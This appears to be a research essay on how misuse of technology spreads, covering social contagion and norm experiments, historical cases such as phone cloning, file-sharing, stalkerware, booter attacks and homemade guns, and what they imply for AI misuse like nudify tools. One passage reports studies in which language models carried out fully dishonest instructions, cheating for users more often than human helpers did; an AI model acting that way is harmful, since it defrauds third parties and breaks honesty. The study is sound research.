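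Awareness of a nudify tool spreads as a simple contagion, and one news story can reach millions of people. Using the tool against a classmate and showing friends the result is risky, and Centola told Undark, an online science magazine, that behaviour that is risky, costly or in need of social validation requires strong ties to spread. By that account, sharing fake images should spread within circles of close friends. Trying the tool alone at home needs nobody's approval, so it may spread as a simple contagion. The same tool could then have two adoption curves, with private trials rising quickly everywhere and open sharing concentrated in a few schools.

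The kind of contagion also determines which links matter. Long ties, which connect people with few or no friends in common, speed up simple contagions because one traveller can carry a disease to a remote village. A complex contagion needs several links between the same two groups, so a harmful practice could stay in one school for months even though its pupils have cousins and teammates elsewhere. Online forums weaken this barrier because a newcomer can see dozens of users at once without knowing any of them.

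*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) qualified the claim about long ties by showing that they speed up complex contagions too if people sometimes adopt before they reach their thresholds. Forecasters therefore cannot count on a shameful practice staying local. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) argues that in large networks a complex contagion can take too many paths to predict from starting conditions, so researchers have to watch the spread as it happens.

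### Measured thresholds

Modellers have usually assumed the thresholds in their models. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, measured thresholds in 399 people who made choices for real money. Each "product" was an urn of 40 balls. Participants who adopted it drew a ball and won 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange, while those who declined got a guaranteed 100 points. The researchers varied how many balls had their colour hidden and whether 90% or 50% of the visible balls were blue. Participants stated in advance whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all of four other people had adopted.

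When 90% of the balls were blue and none were hidden, adopters needed an average of 0.30 others to go first. They needed 1.83 when 50% were blue, and 1.59 when 90% were blue but half of the balls were hidden. Hiding half of the balls also raised the share of people whose choice depended on others from 14% to 58%. So people looked to one another most when they could not judge the product for themselves, and people offered a new tool for fraud or hacking usually can't.

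If the same holds for harmful tools, thresholds should fall as the tools become more reliable, so a better version could raise the maximum level of adoption even if nobody's values change.

Some people needed at most one other adopter for every product, which makes a few early cases of almost anything likely, but not wide spread. When Lazzaro and colleagues put the measured thresholds into a simulated network, the products with 50% blue balls barely spread beyond the two people who started with them. Adding long ties never hindered spread in these simulations, and it helped most with products of moderate appeal.

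The experiment left out harm and shame. Adopting a product hurt nobody, and participants could learn only about the odds from each other's choices. People who already know that a tool works don't need to learn that from others, but they may still care whether others approve of their using it.

In *Integrating behavioural experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change*, researchers estimated individual thresholds in one task and used them to predict the same people's choices in new tasks, with some success. They could also distinguish a setting where most people ignored others from one where most people followed them. For fake nude images, researchers would have to rely on hypothetical questions, since they can hardly pay pupils to make real choices.

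### Norms that depend on other people

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains why people's willingness to do things they think wrong depends on what others do. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on social norms (revised 2023), Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). These expectations correspond roughly to beliefs about descriptive and injunctive norms. Bicchieri adds that the preference itself depends on them, and that the threshold for "enough" differs from person to person.

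In the encyclopedia entry's example, a large group of thieves enters an honest community. People gradually stop expecting honesty from others and see no reason to be honest themselves. The norm can collapse without anyone changing their opinion of theft.

Some people would refuse to make a fake nude image of a classmate whatever anyone else did. In Bicchieri's terms, they are not following a social norm, because their refusal is unconditional. Only people whose refusal is conditional can change their minds as a practice spreads, so the share of unconditional refusers limits how far it can spread. Conditional and unconditional refusers will give the same answer if a survey asks whether making such images is wrong. It would be better to ask whether they would still refuse if half of their friends had done it, though many people may not know.

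People can also misjudge what others think. In one survey the entry describes, all the landlords said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Researchers call this pluralistic ignorance. If every boy in a group privately dislikes fake nudes, each may keep quiet because he thinks the others find them funny.

Bicchieri and Xiao tested in 2009 what happens when people's expectations about what others do conflict with their expectations about what others think one ought to do. They used a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Some players learned how generous earlier players had been, some learned how generous earlier players thought one ought to be, and some learned both. Each kind of information influenced choices when players received it alone or when the two kinds agreed.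 When one pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about what people had done affected choices. So telling pupils at school that almost everyone condemns fake nudes may have little effect if they know several people who make them. News reports of an "epidemic" could weaken restraint by raising estimates of how many people take part.

That experiment involved small sums, and being stingy with a stranger is a much milder wrong than sexual abuse. More people are likely to object to abuse whatever others do, so bad examples should have less effect.

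Norms also weaken when people can hide that they are breaking them. In a 2010 experiment, Bicchieri and Chavez used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The proposer could split $10 evenly, take $8, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. Most participants thought both the even split and the coin were fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would see that they had used it. When the other player could not tell whether the proposer had used the coin or chosen to take $8, taking $8 became the most common choice.

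Fraud with AI-written messages gives the same kind of cover, since the victim usually cannot tell how the messages were written. But secrecy doesn't remove all restraint. According to the same entry, people often follow norms even when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught.

### Visible disorder

If people take their cue from what others do, seeing signs of one offence might make them more likely to commit a different one. *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) tested this in public places in the Netherlands. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that 33% of people dropped a flyer or left it on somebody else's bicycle when the wall beside them was clean, and 69% when it had graffiti on it. The sound of illegal fireworks raised littering near a station from 52% to 80%.

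In the theft experiment, an envelope visibly containing five euros hung out of a postbox. When the postbox was clean, 13% of people took the envelope. According to The Economist (2008), 27% took it when the postbox had graffiti on it and 25% when litter lay around it. Theft roughly doubled, although about three-quarters of people still left the money alone.

A social network where people openly make sexual images of strangers might have a similar effect. On X, for example, some users publicly asked the chatbot Grok for such pictures. A person who sees the pictures could conclude that nobody minds, or that nobody gets punished for making them. Keizer's experiments do not separate these two explanations, but the difference matters for prevention. Removing the pictures would work in either case, while a message about disapproval would work only against the belief that nobody minds.

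The evidence that disorder leads to further violations is weaker than its fame suggests. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker criticised the methods and statistics behind it in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014). Later field experiments in Germany found the effect, but only where breaking the norm demanded little of the offender. Making a fake image in seconds fits that description better than attacking a company's network. Another difficulty is that passers-by could not avoid seeing the graffiti, whereas someone alone with a phone sees only what a feed or group chat shows.

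### How large a minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many determined people it takes to overturn an established convention. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40% of the population. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and both typed a name for a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. After each group had settled on one name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name.

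In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members used the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched, and in those with 25% to 27% the new name reached 72% to 100%. The largest minority that failed to establish the new name was 21%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

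The result matched a simple model in which people remember about their last 12 interactions and choose the name that has paid best. Longer memories raise the tipping point, but it stays well below half. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value, and the design of the experiment supports this. People who used the wrong name lost money, so almost everybody had a reason to follow the majority. By contrast, someone who makes a fake image gains nothing from others doing the same, at least if nobody finds out. The confederates also never gave up, because they were working for the researchers.

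The experiment resembles harmful AI use more closely when people need each other's acceptance. Centola and colleagues name the acceptability of bullying in adolescent chat groups as a possible application. Three boys who keep posting fake images would make up a quarter of a chat group of 12. If a country with 3 million pupils had 1,000 such groups, the 3,000 boys would be 0.1% of all pupils, too few for most surveys to detect, even though every one of their groups might be close to tipping. A quarter of the group may be a useful warning level for a teacher, but it cannot be applied to a national survey.

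### Predicting a tipping point from incentives

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tried to calculate the tipping point in advance. They put 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, mostly of 20. In each round, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. The payoffs then changed person by person until everybody would have earned more from green. Two students who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group was choosing the other colour, so those who switched early paid the most.

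The tipping point follows from two quantities, the benefit b of the preferred colour and the maximum penalty c. Suppose a share s of the group has switched to green. A student who switches meets someone who has not with probability 1 − s. If the penalty in that case is c(1 − s), the expected cost of switching is c(1 − s)². A student who stays with blue expects to pay cs². The difference is c(1 − 2s), so switching pays once b is larger than that, which happens at

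s = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/c.

If the benefit is 40% of the maximum penalty, the tipping point is 30%. Some students will switch sooner because they think their example will speed up the change. In the model, a student who expects to bring the change forward by one round has a personal threshold of only 10% at those payoffs. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would abandon blue if the tipping point was below about 35%, and would otherwise keep choosing it.

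Each of the nine versions of the experiment had six groups.

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that changed norm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Basic, with an opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Basic, with information on what most people preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
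| Basic, with a reward for leaders of change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Basic, with smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Basic, with faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcomes in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions of the experiment. That figure is less impressive because Andreoni and colleagues had estimated part of the model from the same experiment, but the model also did well on groups they had left out of the estimation. It correctly predicted the outcomes in Centola's ten groups too.

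This experiment is the best evidence that tipping is predictable, but the researchers set every benefit and penalty themselves. A forecaster would need to know these values, and nobody knows what a fake image is worth to the person who makes it or how much that person fears exposure. The model predicted only whether a group would change, which is easier than predicting when.

The sharp drop at 35% could mislead forecasters. Suppose a harmful use behaves like the basic version and its benefit is 14% of the penalty. Better software could double the benefit to 28%, which would lower the tipping point from 43% to 36%, with little effect. A slightly larger improvement would lower it below 35%, and most groups would change. A forecaster who had seen several improvements have no effect might wrongly conclude that the next would have none either.

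Tipping should be harder for harmful AI use than it was in the experiment. The students who switched early hoped to change the norm, and people who misuse AI rarely have that aim, although those who sell the tools do. But the penalty in the experiment was unavoidable. If someone can misuse AI in secret, c is close to zero and the formula gives a threshold below zero, so that person would do it even if nobody else did. Social penalties can limit sharing, boasting and selling much better than they can limit private use.

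### Learning what others really think

In Andreoni's experiment, students learned from an opinion poll that most of the others also wanted to change. The poll left every payoff unchanged, yet five of the six groups moved to the new norm, which was better for everyone. News about other people's views can weaken a useful restraint in the same way.

In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin report an experiment they ran before the 2016 American presidential election. They asked 458 people in strongly Republican states whether they would authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Of those who thought the choice was anonymous, 54% agreed, compared with 34% of those who thought it might become known. Among other participants, who first learned that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, the gap disappeared, with 47% agreeing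 in private and 46% in public.

The news made people more willing to act openly on a view that many of them already held, but it did not make private donations more common. For harmful AI use, this suggests that a popular figure who jokes about fake nudes, or a platform that tolerates them, might mainly lead existing users to be more open about it. Other people could then start too, since people copy what they can see. A forecaster who watches only public posts might mistake this new openness for a jump in the number of users.

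The comparison is limited because the donation was small and legal, and it went to an organisation with many supporters, so participants had good reason to think that others agreed with them. Most people condemn sexual images made without consent, and accurate information about that could make people more reluctant to create them. It is most likely to help where pluralistic ignorance exists, as in the group of boys who each think that the others are amused. None of these experiments involved a decision about whether to make a sexual deepfake, so the size of any effect is unknown.

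### Letting an AI system do the cheating

AI can also make people more willing to cheat, even without influence from other people, by doing the dishonest part for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Many used a die-rolling task in which people earned more for reporting higher numbers and could therefore gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 12% to 16% when they delegated the reporting to a machine and only chose its goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated less than those who set a goal.

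Giving an AI a goal instead of step-by-step commands lets people profit from a lie without stating it. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human helpers did. General reminders about ethics had little effect on the models, and an explicit ban on cheating in the specific task worked best. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so these refusal rates are out of date. The finding about people does not depend on a particular model, and it matters more as products move from step-by-step commands to agents that pursue a goal.

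Estimates of the ceiling for AI-assisted fraud based on the number of people who already commit fraud by hand may therefore be too low. People tempted by delegation would probably not call themselves fraudsters. They might ask an agent to get the largest possible refund or insurance payment and not look closely at what it writes. However, the stakes in the experiments were small, no participant risked prosecution, and cheating took money only from the research budget. Delegation should also matter less for nudify tools, because a user who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version has already stated the harmful purpose.

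## How earlier consumer technologies came to be misused

Laboratory experiments leave out much of what surrounds a harmful practice in real life, including victims, police and companies that lose money, but the history of earlier technologies includes them. Five cases have counts of misuse over several years and can serve as a reference class for AI misuse: cloned mobile phones, music file-sharing, phone spyware, for-hire attacks on websites, and homemade guns.

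Criminologists have done little research on how the misuse of technology spreads. Dupont and colleagues describe only three earlier studies that applied diffusion theory to offenders, on fraudulent mortgage lending, illegal music downloading and hacking by young people. Most of the figures therefore come from companies, trade associations and government agencies, which collected them for their own purposes.

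### Cloned phones

American carriers launched cellular service in 1983. Early phones broadcast their identifying numbers without encryption, and criminals with radio scanners captured the numbers and copied them into other phones. Calls from those phones were then charged to the victims' accounts. According to industry testimony in the House Judiciary Committee's *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997), the first significant fraud occurred in 1990, seven years after launch.

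Cloning replaced an older trick. RCR Wireless' *The Crime Defined* describes "tumbling", in which an altered phone showed a different serial number on each call and passed for a new roaming customer. Carriers nearly ended it by checking each number before connecting the call. Cloned phones passed that check because their numbers belonged to real customers.

| Year | Estimated fraud losses | Share of carriers' revenue |
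|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $100 million | |
| 1992 | $300 million | |
| 1993 | $365 million | 3.2% |
| 1994 | $482 million | 3.7% |
| 1995 | $500–800 million | 3.9% |
| 1996 | $650–840 million | 4% |
| 1998 | $150–450 million | under 0.5% to 1.5% |

Most of these estimates originally came from the carriers' trade association. TELECOM Digest's *Cell Phone Fraud Losses Triple in a Year* (1993) gives the first two, and an article reprinted in The Hacker's Encyclopedia, a CD-ROM collection, gives the next two. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellular Fraud Swells Phone Bill to Book Size* gives the revenue shares for 1993 and 1994. For 1995, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that losses would exceed $500 million, while Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, put them at about $800 million a year. For 1998, Gregson (1998), in *Fraud Shows First Decline*,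 quotes the association's forecast of just under $200 million and a carrier's fraud director who expected $450 million. A year later, the association's figure for 1998 was about $150 million.

Most of the growth in fraud losses after 1993 came from growth in the phone market. The figures imply total revenue of about $11 billion in 1993 and $20 billion in 1996. Between those years, losses rose about 2.2-fold, revenue about 1.75-fold, and the share lost to fraud only 1.25-fold. Harmful uses of a dual-use technology can grow quickly just because its ordinary use is growing, and a forecaster who looks only at the number of incidents may mistake this for a rising tendency to misuse it.

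Nobody counted the users of cloned phones, but the losses allow a rough estimate. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cellular Telephone Cloning* (2000) cites average losses of $760 per stolen number, according to the trade association, and $1,606 per cloned phone, according to the Secret Service. At those averages, $800 million in annual fraud losses implies between 500,000 and 1 million cloned accounts a year. The true number was probably lower, since the total included other kinds of fraud. About 50 million Americans were subscribers by 1997, so cloned accounts would have amounted to 1% to 2% of legitimate ones.

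Cloning phones became easier and cheaper. RCR Wireless' *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight* reports that software with simple menus replaced technical skill, and that the street price of a cloned phone dropped from $1,500 to $500 or less because criminals could copy the software freely. At the 1997 hearing, a Secret Service agent's scanner picked up the identities of 86 phones in an hour. She cloned one in under 30 seconds and handed it to the subcommittee's chairman, who made a call on it. Sellers advertised the equipment in a hobbyist magazine, with a note that it was for educational purposes only.

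There is little evidence of what users' friends thought of phone cloning, although open advertising and a street market suggest that buyers felt little shame. When the chairman asked how common cloning was among ordinary people who wanted to save money, the FBI's witness called it a problem but gave no number. A drug enforcement official testified that the traffickers who supplied the country from Colombia and Mexico had already stopped using cloned phones, while gangs inside the United States still used them. The most capable offenders may abandon a method while its total use is still growing.

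### Why cloning collapsed

According to the trade association, losses fell by more than 80% between 1996 and 1998. By then, carriers had tried asking customers for secret codes, but criminals learned to capture those too. Software flagged unusual calling patterns, such as calls from New York and Miami twenty minutes apart, and usually caught a clone within a day or two. Carriers also used radio fingerprinting, a US military method that recognised each phone by small peculiarities in its signal. It cut cloning by up to 80% in some large cities.

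The strongest defence was authentication. The network sends the phone a random number, and the phone combines it with a stored secret key and sends back the result. The network does the same calculation and connects the call only if the answers match. The key never goes over the air, so a scanner captures nothing that a criminal can reuse.

The change in the law came too late to explain most of the fall in cellular fraud. Until April 1998, when Congress removed the requirement, prosecutors had to prove that a person with cloning equipment intended to defraud. But the head of the trade association had already told the House subcommittee in September 1997 that the industry had "turned the corner". Earlier enforcement had not stopped the growth either. The Secret Service doubled its arrests every year from 1991, while losses rose more than sixfold in five years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission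 found 47 cellular fraud cases in a random half of the federal defendants sentenced in 1998 under the law on stolen cards and account numbers. That implies fewer than 100 federal defendants in a year, most of them makers or sellers of cloned phones, though state courts handled more.

Where offenders moved is better evidence of what worked. RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets* reported that cloners had begun to collect numbers in one city and use them in another, because each carrier's defences covered only its own area. The Spokesman-Review described dealers leaving Los Angeles for outlying areas when police there were making 100 arrests a month. These moves show that both defences and arrests had some effect locally. Only technical defences could work wherever offenders went, once enough carriers had installed them.

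Cloning may also have declined because legitimate calls became cheaper. A contributor to the cryptography mailing list argued that the price of legitimate service fell dramatically just as digital networks made cloning harder, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Lower prices also reduce the dollar value of a stolen call, but that should not change the share of revenue lost, because the value of legitimate calls falls too. That share fell by a factor of at least 2.5, even on the carrier's more pessimistic estimate. Cheaper calls probably helped by removing the motive for cloning, but they do not explain why it fell first in large cities and moved to places without the defences.

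The industry's figures may also overstate the improvement. *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999) quotes fraud specialists who thought that carriers were recording some fraud as unpaid bills, though one of them managed a company that sold anti-fraud products and so had a commercial interest in doubting that the problem was over. Criminals were turning to subscription fraud, or opening accounts in false names, which made up half of the 1998 losses. Clarke and colleagues found little sign of such displacement. The two accounts are compatible if the amounts are small, and subscription fraud's half of the $150 million lost in 1998 was less than a tenth of the 1996 losses.

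Cloning did not disappear completely. The association's fraud chief asked why a small carrier would spend $10,000 on equipment "to fix a $2,000 problem". The fraud director who gave the higher estimate for 1998 doubted that losses would fall far below 1% of revenue, because managers would stop paying for further reductions at about that level. After a successful defence, the remaining misuse may depend more on how much defenders will spend than on how many people want to commit it.

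British banks had similar success with payment cards. Levi and Handley (1998), in *Prevention of Plastic Card Fraud*, reported that fraud fell from £165.6 million in 1991 to £97.1 million in 1996, and from 0.38% to 0.09% of card spending. The banks checked applicants' identities, delivered cards securely in high-risk areas and made shops seek approval for smaller purchases. But fraud rose again as shopping moved to the telephone and the internet, where nobody inspects the card, and reached about £610 million in 2008, according to the banking industry.

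### Music file-sharing

Napster, a program for swapping music files over the internet, appeared in June 1999. By 2000 an estimated 70 million people were using such software. The program and the music were free, and users needed no skill beyond typing the name of a song. Copying music without permission also harms its victims much less than a fake nude image does. For these reasons, file-sharing should be an upper limit on how quickly misuse spreads.

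Panas and Ninni (2011), in *Ethical Decision Making in Electronic Piracy*, surveyed 799 undergraduates in Athens about how they began pirating. Of the students asked, 79.3% got help from people they knew personally and 17.4% from contacts on the internet. About 31% started downloading as soon as they heard it was possible, another 23.5% started within a week, and 16% waited more than a year. By comparison, the Iowa farmers waited nine years on average before planting hybrid corn.

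News also spread quickly, as 58% told someone else immediately. Students influenced by internet contacts were more likely to download, but influence from the mass media had no such link. Students who thought downloading was wrong did it less often. Dupont and colleagues write that interpersonal communication swayed 80% of adopters, which goes slightly beyond what the survey asked, since a friend who shows someone how to use a program may be helping a person who had already decided. Some students were also recalling decisions made years earlier, and the sample came from one university.

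American surveys are more useful for the rest of the curve. The market research firm NPD found that music file-sharing peaked in 2005, when 33 million Americans aged 13 and over took part, about one internet user in five. By 2012 the number had fallen to 21 million, or 11% of internet users. Use seems to have followed an S-curve and then declined slowly.

Enforcement against music piracy had a quick effect that partly wore off. A court order closed Napster in 2001, and its users moved to similar programs. In September 2003 the record companies began suing individual downloaders. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% that spring to 14% at the end of the year, but was back up to 22% by early 2005. Some of the drop may have come from downloaders who lied because they feared a lawsuit. Some of the recovery came from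 people using legal music shops, which the question also covered.

Legal streaming probably did more in the long run. Dörr, Wagner and colleagues (2013) found that people preferred free music but accepted paid streaming as an alternative to illegal copying. In NPD's 2012 survey, nearly half of those who had stopped or cut back on file-sharing gave free legal streaming as the main reason. However, *The effect of music streaming services on music piracy among college students* found that frequent streamers were more likely to download illegally, perhaps because heavy computer users tend to do both. That comparison cannot show what the same students would have done without streaming. Many harms, such as fake nude images of a particular classmate, also have no legal substitute.

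### Spyware on partners' phones

Commercial programs that secretly report a phone's messages and location were on sale by 2006, often as tools for watching children or employees. Buyers also install them on their partners' phones. The longest public data series on these programs comes from Kaspersky, a Russian security software company.

| Year | Kaspersky users with such spyware on their phones |
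|---|---|
| 2018 | 40,386 |
| 2019 | 67,500 |
| 2020 | 53,870 |
| 2021 | 32,694 |
| 2022 | 29,312 |
| 2023 | 31,031 |

Kaspersky's count of users with stalkerware on their devices grew by 67% between 2018 and 2019, fell by 57% over the next three years, and has since been roughly flat. Kaspersky attributed the first drop to the pandemic, when people at home with their partners had less need of software to track them. Google also banned advertisements for partner-tracking products in 2020, and American regulators barred one vendor from the surveillance business in 2021.

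Kaspersky's series has serious faults. The company sells protection against spyware, so it had reason to publicise the rise, although it also published the fall. It counts only its own customers, whose number and nationality change from year to year, and the United States banned the sale of its products in 2024. Malwarebytes, a rival company, recorded about 4% more detections of monitoring apps in 2021 than in 2020, while Kaspersky's count fell by 39%. A forecaster with only one of these series could confidently report a collapse or a plateau, depending on which one it was.

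Social disapproval of secretly monitoring a partner is weaker than one might expect. In a 2021 Kaspersky survey of 21,000 people in 21 countries, 30% said it was acceptable in some circumstances. Monitoring software works only while the partner does not know about it, so users rarely tell friends, and imitation probably contributes less to its spread than it did with music piracy. People are more likely to hear of the software from an advertisement or a web search.

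### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working. In 1999, attackers began using many computers at once for this, which at first took some skill. By the early 2010s, "booter" services were selling these attacks to customers, who only had to choose a target and pay. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) reports that these services operate openly on the ordinary web and charge a few pounds for an attack. The British Labour Party called the attacks on its website in 2019 "large-scale and sophisticated", although they came from a booter service.

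Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, argue that illegal online services generally grew large only after someone rented out shared equipment, so that customers needed no technical skill. A small skilled group writes the tools, and a far larger unskilled group pays to use them. When police closed the largest booter, a service that carries out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, in April 2018, Europol said that it had 136,000 registered users and had launched 4 million attacks. For AI misuse, the equivalent step would be moving from a model that people have to install and adjust themselves to a website where they can pay to use one.

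Reliable counts of denial-of-service attacks begin in 2014, when researchers at Cambridge University ran decoy computers that recorded them. In 2019, Ben Collier and colleagues used five years of these data to test the effect of police action. Widely publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single booter, a website that sells such attacks, reduced attacks briefly. In 2016 a hacking forum shut the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with website seizures, cut attacks by about a third for at least 10 weeks.

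The cheapest measure against booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, was search advertising. For six months from late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought advertisements telling young people who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. These advertisements reach people before they first try a service, whereas arrests mostly affect those already involved.

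A second study, by Anh Vu and colleagues in 2025, examined a larger international operation that seized websites in two waves. After the first wave, in December 2022, over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. Worldwide attacks fell by 20–40% for about six weeks at most. The second wave, in 2023, had little effect on attacks, and every seized site returned. However, users expressed growing fear in their discussions, and some operators gave up.

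Offenders' opinions of one another complicate enforcement. Collier, Clayton and colleagues review a theory that arrests can attract people to hacking by making it look exciting, and that respect in these groups depends on technical skill. Running a booter earns little of that respect. In their interviews, the tedium of the work led operators to burn out, and some closed their services. If so, police could achieve more by making the work more tedious than by making it seem more exciting, though the measurements above do not test this directly.

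### Homemade guns

Americans have long been allowed to make guns for their own use. Kits of unfinished parts later made this much easier, and until 2022 sellers generally supplied them without serial numbers or background checks. In 2013 an American activist published the design of a pistol made largely on a 3D printer. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) calls guns made in any of these ways "privately made firearms" and counts those that police recover and submit for tracing.

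The number of suspected privately made guns ("ghost guns") that police recovered and submitted to the ATF for tracing rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 19,273 in 2021, an average of about 85% a year. It then rose 34% to 25,785 in 2022 and 7% to 27,490 in 2023. Part of the earlier growth reflects better reporting, since the ATF was urging police to identify and submit such guns. Recoveries also lag behind sales, as a gun may circulate for years before police find it.

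The slowdown followed a federal rule of August 2022 that required serial numbers and background checks for many of the kits. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. The rule may have contributed to the slowdown, but growth would have slowed at some point anyway, and one year of near-level figures is little evidence. 3D-printed guns may also be becoming a larger share of the total. Everytown, an organisation that campaigns for gun control, gathered police data from 20 cities in which recoveries of these guns rose from just over 30 in 2020 to about 325 in 2024. They are still a small part of the total, but a rule on selling kits does not stop people from printing the main parts at home.

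Gun owners are divided over homemade guns, and this affects how the guns spread. Many hobbyists consider making them a legitimate craft and share their designs openly, which gives offenders instructions and a respectable cover. Criminals value these guns because police cannot trace them to a buyer.

### The five cases compared

| | Cloned phones, US | Music file-sharing | Phone spyware | Attacks for hire | Homemade guns, US |
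|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability appeared | 1983 | 1999 | By 2006 | 1999, for hire by early 2010s | Long-standing, 3D-printed pistol 2013 |
| Misuse first measured | 1991 | 2000 | 2018 | 2014 | 2017 |
| Growth | Threefold in 1991–92, then 22% and 32% a year | Estimated 70 million users in about a year | 67% in 2019 | Uneven | About 85% a year, 2017–21 |
| Peak or plateau | 1996 | 2005 in the US | 2019, though series disagree | None clear | Slower growth by 2023 |
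| What removed friction | Simple copied software | Free, easy program | Ready-made apps | Rented attacks | Kits and shared designs |
| Peers' view | Little evidence, sold openly | Friends taught friends | 30% accept it in some cases | Low prestige for operators | Hobbyists approve of the craft |
| What checked it | Technical defences | Legal streaming, lawsuits briefly | Unclear | Police action, briefly | Possibly the 2022 rule |

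These technologies show no typical delay between invention and misuse. The gap between the table's first two rows runs from one year to fifteen, but much of it reflects how long people took to start counting misuse. Phone companies began counting almost at once because they paid for stolen calls. Spyware had been on sale for about twelve years before Kaspersky's series began, and some buyers had surely misused it from the start. Only the seven-year delay for cloning and the one-year delay for file-sharing provide much evidence about how quickly offenders acted.

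Growth after the first count is easier to compare across cases. In three of them, the number rose by two-thirds or more in at least one year, which gives forecasters a rough idea of rapid early growth. But the numbers count dollars, people and recovered guns, and only the number of people measures uptake. Fake image tools may spread most like file-sharing, since both are cheap, simple and popular among the young, but sharing a song doesn't involve anyone the user knows.

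If Kaspersky's series is accurate, misuse fell substantially in three of the five cases. Even if the five were a random sample of all misused technologies, the true share in which misuse falls substantially could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. These cases therefore show that misuse sometimes falls, which many forecasts of AI misuse leave out, but we cannot estimate from them how often it does.

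### What did the work

Technical defences have the best record in this small group. They worked against phone cloning, and in the extra case of British payment cards they worked for several years. In both cases, the companies that suffered the losses also controlled the system that offenders had to use, so a phone company could refuse to connect a call and a bank could refuse a payment. Nobody is in that position with a 3D printer or a file-sharing program that has no central server. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse requests much as a phone company can refuse calls, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded.

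Carriers also had a different motive from AI companies. They lost up to 4% of their revenue, so they had a financial reason to fix the problem whatever the public thought. When someone uses an AI company's product to defraud a stranger, the stranger bears the loss. Without liability or public pressure, the company has less reason to pay for a defence, so the collapse of phone cloning may be too optimistic a precedent.

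Enforcement mostly reduced misuse only temporarily. The effects on attacks for hire lasted between a few weeks and three months, and downloading partly recovered within about two years of the first lawsuits. Repeated operations could still hold misuse below the level it would otherwise reach, but a forecaster should expect a return towards the earlier trend unless something else has changed.

The role of social norms is difficult to judge because hardly any of the series include a measure of them. The British advertising campaign is the most likely example of norms changing behaviour, but it also told people that they could be prosecuted. File-sharing grew very fast among people who taught one another, and few of them seem to have been ashamed of it. No case in the table shows public disapproval alone reversing a practice that was already common.

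### Which features make a weapon spread

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed innovation, in which a state develops a weapon and restricts access, from open innovation, in which anyone can buy, study and adapt a product. Nuclear weapons are an example of closed innovation, and dynamite is an example of open innovation. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. By the early 1880s, revolutionaries in Russia and Irish republicans in Britain were using it in bombings.

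At first, the Soviet army controlled the AK-47 rifle, but the Soviet Union gave the design to its allies, who made it in enormous numbers. The rifle was cheap, reliable in bad conditions and easy to use with little training, though it was never the most accurate available.

Cronin uses these histories to list features that help a weapon spread among people outside governments. Such weapons tend to be accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and useful for more than one purpose. They are usually mature products rather than the newest ones, and users often combine them with other technologies to increase their effect. They may also be symbolic, like the AK-47, which appears on the flag of Mozambique.

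Several of these match Rogers's five attributes, but concealment and combination are additions that fit crime better. Concealment lowers the risk of punishment, and combination with other technologies helps explain why a tool can be available for years before its misuse grows. Cloning a phone took only a scanner and a cheap computer with the right software, but sharing music files was impractical until many homes had fast enough connections. Cronin's argument implies that forecasters should pay more attention to an older AI model that is free, small and easy to adapt than to the newest model in a laboratory.

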